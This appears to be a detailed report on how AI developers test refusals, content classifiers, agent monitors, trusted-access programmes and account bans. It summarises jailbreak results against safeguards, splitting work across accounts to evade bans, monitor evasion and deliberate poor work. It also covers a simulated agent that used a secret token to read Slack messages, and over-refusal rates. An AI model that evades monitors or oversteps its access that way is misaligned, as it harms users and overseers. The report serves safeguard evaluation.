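In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine tested the remaining layer in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, for the research organisation FAR.AI (*Security Stress Test*, 2026). The model refused every harmful request made directly, including requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The team then used three attacks that required no advanced machine-learning expertise and took an attacker between 15 minutes and two and a half hours. These succeeded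 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. The quickest attack required only the ability to send the model a message. It had already been published for an earlier DeepSeek model and worked on the new one unchanged. While jailbroken, the model kept nearly all of its usefulness in biology, chemistry and coding.

Struppek and colleagues used DeepSeek's own hosted service, so they did not measure what attackers could do by retraining a downloaded copy. The result is still worrying because the model's built-in refusals are the safeguard that remains when someone downloads it. DeepSeek could add a filter to its service or train the next version to resist the published jailbreak, but it can't repair the copies that people already have.

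The potential harm depends on what the model can do. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. The estimate is of general capability rather than weapons knowledge, but it puts the model roughly level with the leading systems of August 2025. A few months before that, Anthropic had applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out the need for them.

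Developers of downloadable models have few substitutes for the missing layers. They can remove dangerous material from the training data, and the effect remains when the weights are released. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that users can restore the missing knowledge by training the model further or including the information in a prompt. The argument that a model is unable to cause harm makes a stronger case for releasing weights, because it does not depend on refusals.

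### The risk of a narrow threat model

When a developer writes its own threat model, weak safeguards can look sufficient because the developer left out the actor or route that would defeat them. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that OpenAI's framework applies only to specific, named and measurable dangers. OpenAI fully tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new compared with what existing tools allow, and its harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy. A serious danger that nobody yet knows how to measure doesn't qualify, though OpenAI puts some such dangers on a separate research list. The first version of the framework also had a category for unknown unknowns, which OpenAI dropped in the 2025 revision.

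Wording can also narrow a threat model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. But a model that greatly sped up an expert team without replacing any of its members might have crossed the old threshold and would probably not cross the new one. A threat model can also be too narrow if it considers only customers, because it then leaves out people who use the model with the filters off, such as the contractors in The Next Web's headline.

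Developers reply that outside experts check their scenarios. OpenAI showed its three High-level biology scenarios to selected third parties for feedback and validation. For the Critical level, it held a two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders, including virologists and synthetic biologists. The workshop helped define the bottlenecks and added safeguards to the list OpenAI is considering.

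This is a partial answer. Reviewers who know the field can spot an unrealistic route or a missing actor, mistakes that testing would not reveal. But OpenAI chose the reviewers and has not published their comments. The workshop dealt with a level of biological risk that Astra had not reached, and OpenAI describes no similar review of the cyber scenarios in its public summary, though the release depended much more on them. The answer would be stronger if reviewers could add their own scenarios and report publicly whether OpenAI had tested them.

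A narrow focus is sometimes justified. In 2025, Anthropic aimed its strongest filters at a narrow class of harmful information, and covering a broader class would have blocked more legitimate science. Outsiders can judge such choices better when the developer publishes its threshold and evidence. MCNAIR examined Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare specialists needed for a novel weapon, and pointed out that most of the evidence came from labour-intensive tests with human red-teamers. Outsiders cannot examine OpenAI's scenarios in this way because they are private.

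The definitions are also still changing. OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). If the new version adds a threat actor or lowers the threshold for harm, OpenAI will have to test Astra's safeguards against that version, even if the model and safeguards stay the same.

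## Testing refusals and content filters

A policy that sorts requests into prohibited, dual-use and benign protects people only if safeguards enforce it during the conversation. The first safeguard is the model's trained refusals. Classifiers also screen the conversation text, and when the model works as an agent, a monitor checks its actions.

### Refusals built into the model

To test refusals, OpenAI switches off the surrounding safeguards and sends the model requests from real traffic, red-teaming and synthetic data held out of training. A grader checks whether each reply breaks the policy. The test measures safe completion rather than refusal, so a model can pass by answering only the harmless part of a question. For cybersecurity, OpenAI also grades what the model does with its tools. It scores each run from 0 (clearly disallowed) to 1 (safe) and averages the scores over three sources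 of real chats and five sets of simulated environments in which the model acts as an agent.

The biology scores go back several model generations. The older scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which reports the same scores as Astra's system card for the two models that appear in both.

| Model | Severe requests handled safely | Dual-use requests handled safely | Benign requests not refused |
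|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0% | 92.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 95.5% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 97.0% | 97.8% |

GPT-5.4 was safer than GPT-5.2, but it refused three in ten harmless requests. The next two models were much more useful and slightly less safe. Astra failed on 0.2% of severe requests, down from Sol's 5.7%, but it refused 2.2% of harmless requests, twice Sol's 1.1%. Most people would accept that trade where the risk is severe biological harm, though biologists whose harmless questions are refused may not.

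Sol handled 94.3% of severe biology requests safely in the ordinary test, but refused only 10.3% of the severe biology prompts in OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks. The low score mostly reflects the choice of prompts, which attacker models had written to jailbreak past GPT models. It also makes Astra's lead look far larger on that set.

Choosing prompts this way exaggerates progress and can show progress where there is none. Suppose two models are equally robust, and each fails on a different tenth of all possible attacks. If a tester collects only the attacks that beat the older model, that model scores 0% and the newer one 100%. If the failures are independent instead, the newer model scores about 90%. Astra is probably more robust than Sol, since it also did better against adaptive attackers that OpenAI had kept out of its training. But Astra's score on the fixed set is more informative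 than the gap between the two models' scores.

Astra's score may also be biased, because OpenAI trained the model on attacks, and a model can learn to recognise one attacker's habits without becoming robust to others. Half the prompts therefore came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. OpenAI reports only combined scores for the two halves, 91.5% for cyber prompts and 98.2% for severe biology prompts. Even if Astra refused every prompt in the other half, it must have refused at least 83% of the held-out cyber prompts and about 96% of the held-out severe biology prompts to reach those scores.

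A high refusal score can also come from refusing too much. GPT-6 Luna, a small, cheap model that OpenAI released later in September, refused 87.5% of the cyber prompts, while the larger GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8%. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the compliance rate on harmless ones in an index that gives refusals more weight. If the index counted only refusals, a model that refused everything would top the ranking. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, so it leaves out most of the dual-use requests that developers find hardest.

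### Error rates when harm is rare

A classifier can miss harmful conversations or flag harmless ones, and testers need to measure these errors separately. Recall is the share of harmful conversations that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful. It depends on how common harm is as well as on the classifier, and severe harm is very rare in ordinary traffic.

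Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier has 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. A second classifier checks every conversation the first one flags. It also has 95% recall, and it wrongly upholds 1% of the false flags.

| | Harmful conversations | Harmless conversations | Share that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
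| Flagged by the first classifier | 95 | about 50,000 | about 0.2% |
| Flagged by both classifiers | about 90 | about 500 | about 15% |

If the service blocked everything the first classifier flagged, it would block about 500 innocent conversations for every harmful one. The second classifier reduces the innocent conversations blocked from 50,000 to 500. It also lets through about five of the harmful conversations that the first one caught, so the whole system's recall falls to about 90%. A developer who reports only the second classifier's recall would make the system look better than it is.

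A balanced test set would hide the first classifier's low precision on real traffic. On 100 harmful and 100 harmless conversations, that classifier alone would flag 95 harmful ones and an average of 0.5 harmless ones, for a precision above 99%. Assessors therefore need the false-positive rate on traffic similar to real use. They also need to know what happens after a flag, because a precision of 0.2% is acceptable if a flag only triggers another automated check, but not if it closes an account.

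### OpenAI's two-stage filter

OpenAI uses the same two-stage design for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In the first stage, fast classifiers scan every conversation for these topics without judging whether the content is harmful. Flagged messages go to a slower model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, that compares the response with a taxonomy of threats. The system blocks the response if it falls into a high-risk category. A student's question about how vaccines work would probably go to the second stage and then pass.

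A flag from the first-stage topic classifiers doesn't block anything, so OpenAI can set them to flag too much. False flags use computing time instead of annoying users. But a harmful conversation that the classifiers miss never reaches the safety reasoner. Testing the reasoner alone would therefore overstate the protection, and OpenAI reports recall for the two stages together.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured recall on users' prompts, on the model's output, and overall. In biology, recall was 87.7% on prompts, 89.7% on output and 94.8% overall, so examining both appears to catch noticeably more than examining either alone. In cybersecurity, recall was 74.9% on prompts, 79.8% on output and 80.6% overall, which suggests that screening prompts adds very little to screening output.

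OpenAI built the test from difficult material: borderline cases from real traffic, conversations from its own investigations, and synthetic examples of behaviour it had not seen in production. The 80.6% recall therefore doesn't mean that one in five harmful cyber requests gets past the filter in ordinary use. Recall could also be lower against a skilled attacker, who would look for the kinds of request that the filter misses. OpenAI gives no false-positive rate alongside the recall figures, so readers can't estimate precision or tell how many legitimate users the filter blocks.

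The filter's rules are stricter than the model's own. They restrict some dual-use help that the model would otherwise give, such as chained exploit development for users outside the trusted access programme. A blocked answer therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model failed. Testers who score both layers need to judge each by its own rules.

### Classifiers that read activations

Some classifiers read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, instead of the text itself. OpenAI first deployed them with GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheaper Terra, and kept them for Astra. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check examines the content. It then blocks the answer or lets it continue. A false alarm therefore delays the answer only briefly.

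Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes these classifiers separately for each one. A good result on Sol is therefore weak evidence about Astra, and assessors need to repeat the test for each new model. Coverage can also differ within a model family. OpenAI did not use activation classifiers on GPT-5.6 Luna, although it rated Luna, like Sol and Terra, High in biology and cybersecurity.

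The simplest activation classifier is a linear probe. At each token (a word or part of a word), it multiplies the activations *a* by a set of learned weights *w* and adds a constant *b*, giving a score *z* = *w*·*a* + *b*. A higher score means harm is more likely. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate language model needs about 8 billion.

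Training a probe to stop an answer partway through is harder. The training labels mark each whole exchange as harmful or harmless, but the probe has to score every token. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may begin with the same words. If both appear equally often in training, a standard method pushes the probe towards a 50% estimate of harm throughout the shared opening, even though nothing harmful has happened yet.

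Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic weight each token's error in proportion to e^(*z*/*τ*), where *z* is the probe's score for that token and *τ* controls how sharply the weighting favours high scores. Tokens scored as harmless then have little influence on training, so the probe receives little penalty for scoring the opening of a harmful answer as harmless. A confident false alarm gets a heavy penalty. The researchers also average the scores over 16 tokens during training so that one odd word doesn't cause a whole answer to be flagged. On about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming, their probe did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model.

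### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method from which Anthropic's main filters developed. The method uses a constitution, which is a list of permitted and restricted content in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining school chemistry, and the restricted list includes purifying restricted chemicals. A helpful-only model writes requests and answers for each category. The developers then multiply these examples through translation, paraphrase and known jailbreaks, add a large pool of harmless material, and train the classifiers on the result. To cover a new threat, they can edit the list and generate new training data.

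The original system had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. After each token, the output classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the system stopped the answer if the estimate crossed a threshold. On held-out jailbreak attempts concerning chemical weapons, the model refused more than 95% with the classifiers and 14% without them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

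The same paper reports that red-teamers spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but they were attacking an earlier prototype that refused far more legitimate requests. The 3,000 hours and the 0.38 points therefore describe different systems, and together they don't show that one system was both that robust and added so few refusals. The red-teaming also revealed that, for a time, users could receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Testing only the classifier's decisions would have missed this fault, because it lay outside the classifiers.

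Cunningham and colleagues later found attacks in which the input and output could each look harmless when read separately. The attacks made the model less useful. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. This took more compute, so they put a classifier that needed less compute in front of it, and finally replaced that first classifier with a linear probe.

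| System | Computing cost of the filter (last generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million red-team attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

In the final version, the probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the second-stage classifier. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45, rather than letting the classifier overrule the probe, because the two tend to make different mistakes.

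The improvement in robustness is less certain than the savings in computing, which are large and easy to verify. Red-teamers counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got the system to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. They found 13 in the last-generation system over 695,000 attempts and one in the final system over 198,000. At the last-generation system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four, so finding one is encouraging. At the exchange classifier's rate, they would have produced about two, and the difference between one and two could easily be luck. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards between some rounds, which makes the rates harder to compare.

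Anthropic measured the 0.05% refusal rate in a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the classifiers ran on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and recorded what they would have refused without blocking anything. This does not directly show how many of those refusals were mistakes, though the base-rate example suggests that most were. In 10 million conversations, a 0.05% refusal rate means 5,000 refusals. If 100 of the conversations were harmful and the system caught them all, precision would be only 2%.

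### Fallback to a weaker model

When a filter blocks a harmless request, the user normally gets no answer. With Claude Fable 5, a less capable model can answer instead. The Fable 5 system card (Anthropic, 2026) describes a cyber filter with the same design as the final Constitutional Classifiers, in which a probe screens all traffic and a trained classifier examines what the probe flags. Other classifiers cover biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers, and work on building frontier AI. If one of them flags a request in Anthropic's apps, the most recent Claude Opus model answers, and the app shows the user which model replied.

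With the fallback, a security professional whose harmless question triggers the filter still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. Anthropic can therefore tolerate lower precision in the filter than it could if every flag ended in a refusal.

Using Opus as the fallback also changes what assessors need to measure. If the classifier works, a malicious user can get at most what Opus will provide, so the safety of the arrangement depends on Opus's abilities and its own safeguards. The fallback at launch was Opus 4.8, which succeeded in 8.8% of attempts on a test of building working exploits for the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine. Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable without the extra safeguards, succeeded in 88.4%. Anthropic concluded that Fable gives no uplift on cyber tasks beyond Opus 4.8.

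The comparison will change over time because the fallback is always the most recent Opus. By August 2026, Anthropic was sending Fable's flagged biology requests to Opus 5. A stronger Opus model gives legitimate users better answers, but it also gives malicious users more help, even if Fable and its classifiers stay the same. An assessment of Fable therefore needs updating whenever Anthropic replaces the fallback model.

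Anthropic supports its conclusion with ExploitBench, where the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts to build exploits (99.3% recall). But attempts could last up to 300 turns, and the flag came after 27 turns on average. The model could have done useful work for an attacker before then. For long tasks, assessors should check how much the model had achieved by the time the classifiers flagged the attempt, as well as whether they flagged it.

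According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, Fable's original safeguard for work on frontier AI was to give deliberately weaker help without telling the user. Developers and researchers objected, including the policy analyst Dean W. Ball, who called the practice "shockingly hostile". Anthropic quickly replaced this safeguard with the visible fallback. The change made testing easier, because outside testers can't count false positives if a degraded answer looks like an ordinary one.

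### The cost to legitimate users

An average refusal rate can hide a much higher rate for a small group of users. If 1% of a service's traffic concerns biology and all its refusals fall there, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% means that the service refuses 5% of biology conversations. Cunningham and colleagues saw signs of such a concentration in their probe, which flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Developers should therefore report false positives for the most affected professions as well as for all users.

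The choice of test questions can also hide how often safeguards block legitimate work. Anthropic tested Fable 5, with its classifiers active, on harmless requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages. Through the API, with no system prompt, the model refused 0.01% of them. But Anthropic said in its launch announcement that harmless requests sometimes trigger the classifiers and that the safeguards were stricter than it would like. The test probably included few requests resembling the biology and security work that the classifiers cover. If so, the 0.01% rate is a poor estimate of how often a virologist's harmless requests would be refused.

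Developers have deliberately accepted some blocking of harmless requests. OpenAI estimated that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. The safeguards also obstructed harmless users, so OpenAI let people in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. Fable's fallback is similar, but users don't have to request it. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept a wide safety margin in cybersecurity but reduced false positives from their level at Fable 5's launch. The filters still trigger more often than those on Opus 5.

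The same request can also get a different response depending on the product. Anthropic's Messages API, the standard interface for developers who build on its models, blocks flagged requests to Fable 5 by default and returns the reason to the developer. Developers can turn on the fallback or write their own. In some other Claude interfaces, the fallback is automatic and nobody can turn it off. A test in the app is therefore a poor guide to how often a developer's customers will see a refusal.

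Standing instructions also affect the results. Anthropic adds its own to every conversation on claude.ai, its consumer service, while developers using the API write their own or use none. On harmful requests across the 16 policy areas, Fable 5 gave a harmless response 96.94% of the time through the API without standing instructions and 98.51% of the time on claude.ai, where the failure rate was therefore about half as high. Over-refusal was higher on claude.ai, at 0.49% compared with 0.01%. Each pair of figures applies only to the setup in which it was measured, so combining the better figure from each would not describe any actual product.

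### Monitoring what agents do

Content filters look for harmful requests and answers, but an agent can do damage while working on an innocent task. In one of OpenAI's simulations, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret access token in the settings of a running service and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. Nothing in the conversation showed that Astra had permission to take the token.

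OpenAI's misalignment monitor reads an agent's written reasoning and actions along with the conversation, and checks for signs that the agent is exceeding the user's instructions, for example by moving sensitive data or making destructive changes that nobody requested. If it detects a potentially severe problem, it can automatically pause or end the conversation. In some products, the user can then review what happened and decide whether to resume, with the monitor still running. Business customers can also have alerts sent to their own security teams.

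The monitor runs alongside the agent instead of approving each action in advance. This avoids delaying the work, but OpenAI warns that harmful actions can happen before the monitor intervenes, and that it may miss some. If an agent can delete a database in one command, a monitor that detects the deletion a minute later has limited value. A useful test would measure how long the monitor takes to pause the agent after a harmful action, and how much damage the agent can do in that time.

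The monitor's coverage is also uneven. It doesn't run on Astra in the Chat Completions API, and it can only raise alerts for some requests in the Responses API. Because of privacy commitments to some customers, a detailed explanation of a pause isn't always available. A developer should therefore report the monitor's recall together with the share of agent traffic that it can stop.

Severe incidents are rare in OpenAI's simulations, so precision is again a problem. The company took 54,218 past coding tasks by its own staff and had Astra produce a new final turn for each, with another model simulating tool responses. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns (0.063%) and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. If severe incidents really occur in about 0.063% of turns, a monitor with a false-positive rate of 0.5% would raise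 about eight false alarms for every real one, and each false alarm could interrupt someone's work.

The simulation suggests that Astra misbehaves less often than Sol, but it is weaker evidence of how often either model misbehaves. The counts come from the monitor, so they exclude anything it missed. To measure what share of misbehaviour the monitor catches, testers need cases where they already know the agent misbehaved. OpenAI's honeypot test supplied some, but breaking into a planted target is conspicuous. OpenAI acknowledges that subtler misbehaviour, such as deliberately doing poor work, can be hard to distinguish from an honest mistake. Tests have also shown that models can sometimes evade such monitors.

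## Testing access limits, account enforcement and rapid response

A developer has to decide what to do about accounts whose conversations a monitor flags, who may use a less restricted model, and how to fix weaknesses that people find after release. This work depends on staff and written procedures, which are harder to test than a classifier. A developer can run a classifier on thousands of stored conversations in an afternoon. But to test an identity check, it has to send people with false credentials through it, and to test a repair process, it has to give staff a weakness to fix. System cards describe these layers more often than they report test results for them.

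### Trusted access and restricted versions

An identity check makes it harder to open an account under a false name or to return after a ban. Vetted-access programmes also require applicants to explain what they do and why they need the model. Approved users may get fewer refusals from the ordinary model, or access to a version that nobody else can use.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers of Daybreak, the company's trusted access programme for cybersecurity. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, while Daybreak Red adds models trained for cybersecurity, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber. On an internal test of advanced requests, including chains of exploits, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% by default. Daybreak Blue access raised this only to 2.0%, because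 the model's own refusals remained.

Daybreak Blue makes a large difference for other work. With standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that an attacker could use a flaw. With Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%, and its completion rate for cyber red-teaming tasks rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. OpenAI presents these results as evidence that the safeguards let verified defenders work. They also indicate how much a malicious user could gain by passing as a defender. Approval doesn't unlock everything, since Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests on the advanced test even with Daybreak Blue.

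The 92% figure applies to a configuration that most members of Daybreak Blue can't use. According to OpenAI's help page for the programme, by November 2026 Astra kept its standard safeguards for Blue members and refused fewer requests only for organisations approved for Red. OpenAI was working on extending the change to Blue. Assessors therefore need to check what each tier unlocks on each model.

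Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI first gave Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, including the US government and companies in the trusted access programme, and would widen access after monitoring how the model performed with them. OpenAI declined to name the organisations, so outsiders can't judge how strictly it chose them.

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, its version of Fable 5 without the cyber safeguards. Only partners in Project Glasswing, a group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, received access. Anthropic also planned a programme for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. Separating permissions this way limits the damage from a stolen account, since the cyber safeguards would still apply to anyone using a stolen biology account.

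### Compromised and dishonest members

A trusted access programme can fail because someone steals a member's account or a member is dishonest. Daybreak's rules address both risks. Individual applicants must verify their identity and use a physical security key, and OpenAI disables sign-in by password, email code or text message on their accounts. Members may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not pass their access on to customers. Reduced refusals are off by default.

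The security key makes a stolen password useless, but it doesn't stop a member with bad intentions. To stop such members, the developer depends on vetting applicants and monitoring what members do afterwards. It could test these safeguards before release by hiring people to apply under false identities, take over test accounts and use approved accounts for work outside their scope. It could measure the share of false applications that succeed and how long staff take to notice a problem and withdraw access from every product. It should also measure how many genuine defenders it turns away. OpenAI sets out its entry requirements in detail, but Astra's system card reports no test of this kind.

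The risk of misuse depends on the number of members as well as the quality of the vetting. Suppose each member has an independent 0.5% chance per year of misusing their access or losing their account to an attacker. The chance of at least one such case in a year is about 22% with 50 members and over 99% with 1,000. A programme that was safe enough for a few partners may need faster detection once it admits hundreds, even if the vetting is just as strict.

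Some people can reach a restricted model without being customers. Fortune (2026) reported in April, citing Bloomberg, that a handful of people in a private Discord chat had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted predecessor of Mythos 5, on the day Anthropic announced it. They succeeded partly because one of them was a third-party contractor. Tests of how carefully Anthropic vetted its partners would probably have missed this route, so access tests should include contractors and suppliers.

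Access controls can also lack the user information needed to enforce a new restriction. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Rehearsing how to cut off one group of users might have exposed this gap before release.

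### Account review and bans

Developers usually respond to suspicious accounts in stages. OpenAI may send an account that reaches a defined risk threshold to a deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to a human reviewer. The company can then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, invite the user to apply for trusted access or restrict the account's use of advanced biology and cyber capabilities. In the most worrying cases, it suspends or bans the account. It may also act on dual-use requests if they suggest malicious intent or escalate towards a harmful outcome.

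Account bans protect best against actors who need many answers. If each harmful query has an independent 5% chance of triggering a ban, an actor who needs 60 answers has a 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, chance of getting them all on one account, compared with 95% for an actor who needs only one. If the actor learns to look less suspicious and the risk per query falls to 1%, the chance of getting all 60 answers on one account rises to about 55%.

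New accounts weaken account enforcement further, because an actor can keep the answers already collected. The following figures assume that a query that triggers a ban gives no answer and that every replacement account works.

| Accounts available | Chance of getting all 60 answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6% |
| 2 | 18% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 78% |

With unlimited accounts, the actor would lose about three to bans on average before finishing. The bans would delay the actor by half an hour if replacing each account takes ten minutes, but by nearly a week if a strong identity check makes it take two days. An assessor therefore can't judge bans without knowing how hard it is for a banned actor to get a new account.

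Clymer and colleagues propose measuring the effect of account bans separately, since a red team that keeps losing its accounts has less time to look for jailbreaks. In their main evaluation, the developer tells red-teamers when it would have banned them, but lets them continue and adds a penalty to the time they have spent evading the safeguards. A second red team tries to get past the identity checks, and its results determine the size of the penalty. Experts adjust the estimate for illegal methods that the testers can't use. The developer needs to repeat this second evaluation only when the identity checks change.

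Banning an account after a day of review does little against someone who collects all 60 answers in an afternoon. Before release, a developer could replay old misuse cases through the review process and measure how many answers each account would have received before staff acted.

The same test should include legitimate users, because small error rates add up over many queries. If each harmless query had a 0.1% chance of causing a ban, a biologist who sent 1,000 of them would have about a 63% chance of losing the account. OpenAI acknowledges that account enforcement is a coarse tool for dual-use work and offers trusted access partly for this reason. Astra's system card gives no figures for how many malicious accounts the company catches, how fast it bans them, how often they return or how many bans are mistakes.

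### Activity that account review can miss

An attacker who splits harmful work across separate conversations can remember all of them, while the AI agent retains nothing from one to the next. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) proposes gathering evidence across a user's sessions about which relevant capabilities the user has accumulated. Its detector examines this record instead of judging each session alone.

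Magnet links sessions by user ID, so it works less well against an attacker with several IDs. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) acknowledges the same weakness in its own user-level defence, but notes that creating and switching accounts may leave a detectable pattern. It also cites a real espionage campaign in which attackers split intrusions into plausible requests to Anthropic's models. Anthropic disrupted the campaign in part by identifying and banning the accounts, which shows that account enforcement can help against a sophisticated group. However, Anthropic's report did not specify how the attackers divided the work among accounts.

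Splitting work across companies is harder to detect. Suppose each of three services starts a review after 25 suspicious queries from one account. An actor who sends 20 queries to each never triggers a review, though sending all 60 to any one of them would have. A developer testing only its own product can't measure this, but it can at least run scenarios in which the actor arrives with part of the work already done and needs only a few more answers.

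A company that builds an app on OpenAI's API may send requests from thousands of people through one account. OpenAI lets these customers attach an identifier to each end user's traffic, so it can act against one person without cutting off the whole app. Assessors should ask what share of traffic carries the identifier, and whether a blocked user can get a new one by signing up to the app again.

Account review also depends on records. Under zero data retention, OpenAI doesn't keep an eligible business's prompts or answers after processing a request. In August 2026, its safety systems for this traffic judged each interaction separately, so they couldn't detect patterns across several. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a remedy called Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns in data that the customer stores or encrypts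 with its own keys. OpenAI receives only a limited signal about the kind of risk, and its staff can't read the flagged content unless the customer shares it. This protects honest customers' privacy but makes it harder to investigate a customer who is involved in the misuse. By November, businesses that used GPT-6 Cyber through the API under zero data retention had to set up Private Safety Processing.

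Anthropic initially required all customers using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to let it keep their traffic for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. It has since relaxed the rule for some business customers. Even 30 days of records may cover only part of a campaign that lasts for months. An assessor should therefore run the same slow attack, split across many requests, on logged and unlogged traffic and report how much protection is lost on each.

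### Finding and ranking jailbreaks

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report weaknesses. It works as a safeguard if the developer learns of a jailbreak before malicious users do, and it also provides evidence about the other safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* suggests using bounties as a continuous signal of risk after release. But a lack of reports is reassuring only if capable people are trying and the reward is worth their time. A developer should therefore publish how many people took part, how long they worked and what they found. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that also buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay.

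Threat intelligence staff look for attacks that nobody reports. They investigate suspicious activity on the service and follow what people share or sell elsewhere. Anthropic has promised to give the US government its threat intelligence reports before publishing them. A developer could test these staff before release by having red-teamers use a jailbreak on the service without warning them, then measuring how long they take to notice it.

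Once someone finds a jailbreak, staff have to decide how urgent it is. Anthropic is drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many offensive tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. For the most severe class, Anthropic would start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirmed the severity.

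Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools helps staff ignore trivial findings, but the same jailbreak then scores lower as rival models improve. If every developer uses its competitors as the baseline, the level of help they all consider acceptable can rise without anyone deciding that it should. OpenAI avoids this problem in its biology threshold by using a fixed 2021 baseline.

People who report jailbreaks have little influence over what happens next. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave reports on his experience as head of FAR.AI, which tests models for many frontier developers. He says the companies listen, but dispute how severe a finding is, set their own repair schedules and don't guarantee that they will act. Before release, an assessor could ask for a written deadline for each severity level and find out who can overrule the developer's rating.

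### Repairing a weakness

The public record of Fable 5's suspension in June 2026 describes a repair in unusual detail. Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit the flaw. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, reports that the government issued its order after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Anthropic considered the problem minor and found that every other model it tested, including several much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

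Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The 99% figure doesn't establish how well the classifier stops new variations of the technique. The new classifier also wrongly flagged routine coding and debugging requests more often than before. The 19-day suspension is an imprecise measure of repair time because it included negotiations with the government and a dispute over severity, but it shows that a developer can withdraw a model from everyone at once.

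After a repair, developers need regression tests to check that the fix works and has not weakened the system elsewhere. A good set includes the original attack, variations that the developer did not use to train the fix, older jailbreaks and ordinary tasks. OpenAI reports no material regressions on the old jailbreaks it tried against Astra, but the system card doesn't give the rapid-response team's usual repair time.

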